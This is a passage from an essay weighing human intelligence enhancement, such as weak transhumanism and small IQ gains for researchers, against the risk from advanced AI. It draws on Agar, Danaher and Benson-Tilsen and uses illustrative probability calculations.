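The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds much of this too speculative. If radically enhanced people were bored by today's mathematics, they could presumably find harder problems to enjoy. Computers have already extended people's intellectual powers far beyond what was possible in the eighteenth century, and the reviewer doubts that this has made Descartes' genius any less valuable.

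Superhuman AI could strengthen Agar's case, because the more capable AI becomes, the less reason there is to change people for benefits such as new medical cures. One objection to Agar is that radically enhanced scientists might cure cancer, which would surely be worth some loss of internal goods. In Danaher's account, Agar replies that people can have both, because machines can help find the cure while humans remain much as they are. Chess players, for example, have kept the internal goods of their game even though engines play it much better.

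But this assumes that the machines are safe. Danaher sets out Agar's choice as a decision tree, in which people either enhance themselves radically or do not, and then either obtain the external goods or fail to. The tree has no branch for AI that causes a catastrophe. Suppose a woman thinks a future of radically enhanced people would be worth 20 percent less than one in which people keep what they now value, and that a catastrophe would leave nothing of value. If the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent without radical enhancement, then radical enhancement would have to bring it below 12.5 percent before she should prefer it, because

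0.8 × (1 − 0.125) = 1 − 0.30

Agar writes that if having posthuman children is the only way to avoid the apocalypse, "then I say ...". But halting AI development is another possible way, and would probably be quicker.

### Radical ends through moderate steps

Some philosophers have proposed a way to reach radical enhancement without the losses that worry Agar. Under this proposal, called weak transhumanism, each generation would enhance itself moderately, get used to the result and then decide whether to go further. After enough generations, people would have abilities that seem radical to us but ordinary to them.

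Under the proposal, nobody may gain more than a moderate amount compared with their own abilities, measured from about the age of two. Some of the enhancement must therefore take place before birth or in early childhood, before a person has values and memories to lose. If the only next step available to a generation is radical, that generation must stop.

Agar argues in his letter that a loss can be worth preventing even when it happens gradually. Dementia that develops slowly may be less frightening than dementia that arrives overnight, but people still have good reason to prevent it. The comparison is less persuasive when the change takes place between generations, because no individual loses anything she once had. Agar accepts that children born into a posthuman society would not suffer the losses he describes, though their parents might if the children came to see them as primitive.

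Weak transhumanism is far too slow to help anyone keep up with AI. At 7.3 IQ points per 25-year generation, raising the average IQ from 100 to the top of the human range would take about 325 years. But people could begin with a moderate step and leave later generations to decide about the rest, so they do not have to choose now between moderate and radical enhancement.

### A help too small or too late

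Someone who doesn't demand parity could still think small gains are pointless. Benson-Tilsen argues in his *FAQ* that people facing disaster should pursue the options that could avert it, however unlikely each is to succeed, and not settle for easy improvements that wouldn't avert it. If alignment is as hard as he believes, five more IQ points per researcher may be an improvement of that kind.

Small gains might even do harm by helping AI development more than alignment. Researchers who make AI more capable can try many ideas in parallel and combine whatever works, so they benefit from more fairly clever colleagues. Progress in alignment often consists of discovering why an approach must fail, and newcomers have to understand most of the known obstacles before they can contribute. *HIA and X-risk part 2* therefore suggests that alignment would benefit most from extremely able people, while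 AI development would also benefit from somewhat abler ones. Benson-Tilsen lists this among possible reasons to think amplification is harmful, not all of which he believes. The list assumes that everyone can have the enhancement, so the worry does not apply to a course that only safety staff take.

A small gain in ability could be enough to solve alignment, because nobody knows that the required level is far out of reach. If that were known, a small gain would be useless. Suppose solving alignment takes between 0 and 100 points more than the ablest safety researcher now has, with every value in that range equally likely. Five more points would then give her a 5 percent chance of reaching the required level, and 50 more points would give her a 50 percent chance. The small gain would be worth a tenth as much as the large one.

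It could also come much sooner. Suppose that adults could have the five points in a year, while researchers with the 50 points would be ready in 40 years. The chance that each gain is large enough and arrives before AGI would be:

| Yearly chance of AGI | 5 points after 1 year | 50 points after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.7% |

These numbers are invented and favour both options, since they allow no time for the research itself. No drug or course has yet given researchers a lasting five-point gain. But the table shows that a small gain is not necessarily a worse bet than a large one. If the required level were certainly at least 30 points away, the middle column would be all zeros, and Benson-Tilsen would be right to ignore small gains in general ability.

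One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* infers that good strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence, since millions of people have IQs above 145 yet almost none of them work on the risks from AI. If so, a huge gain in IQ could be as disappointing as a small one. Benson-Tilsen expects qualities such as wisdom and persistence to be even harder to enhance than intelligence, so he wants to amplify the intelligence of many people, hoping that some will happen to have those qualities. Another commenter is more optimistic and thinks that raising average IQ by only 20 or 30 points might make a significant difference, because humans are barely intelligent enough to have developed technology at all.

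Choosing a small gain now rarely means giving up a larger one later. In the discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter who is trying to make gene editing more efficient still thinks that smart people working on alignment today are the most likely to solve it. The commenter works on editing partly because it would be a pity to win a pause in AI development and have no plan for using it. Gene editing and alignment research may compete for money, but an hour's training for code reviewers would take very little from either.
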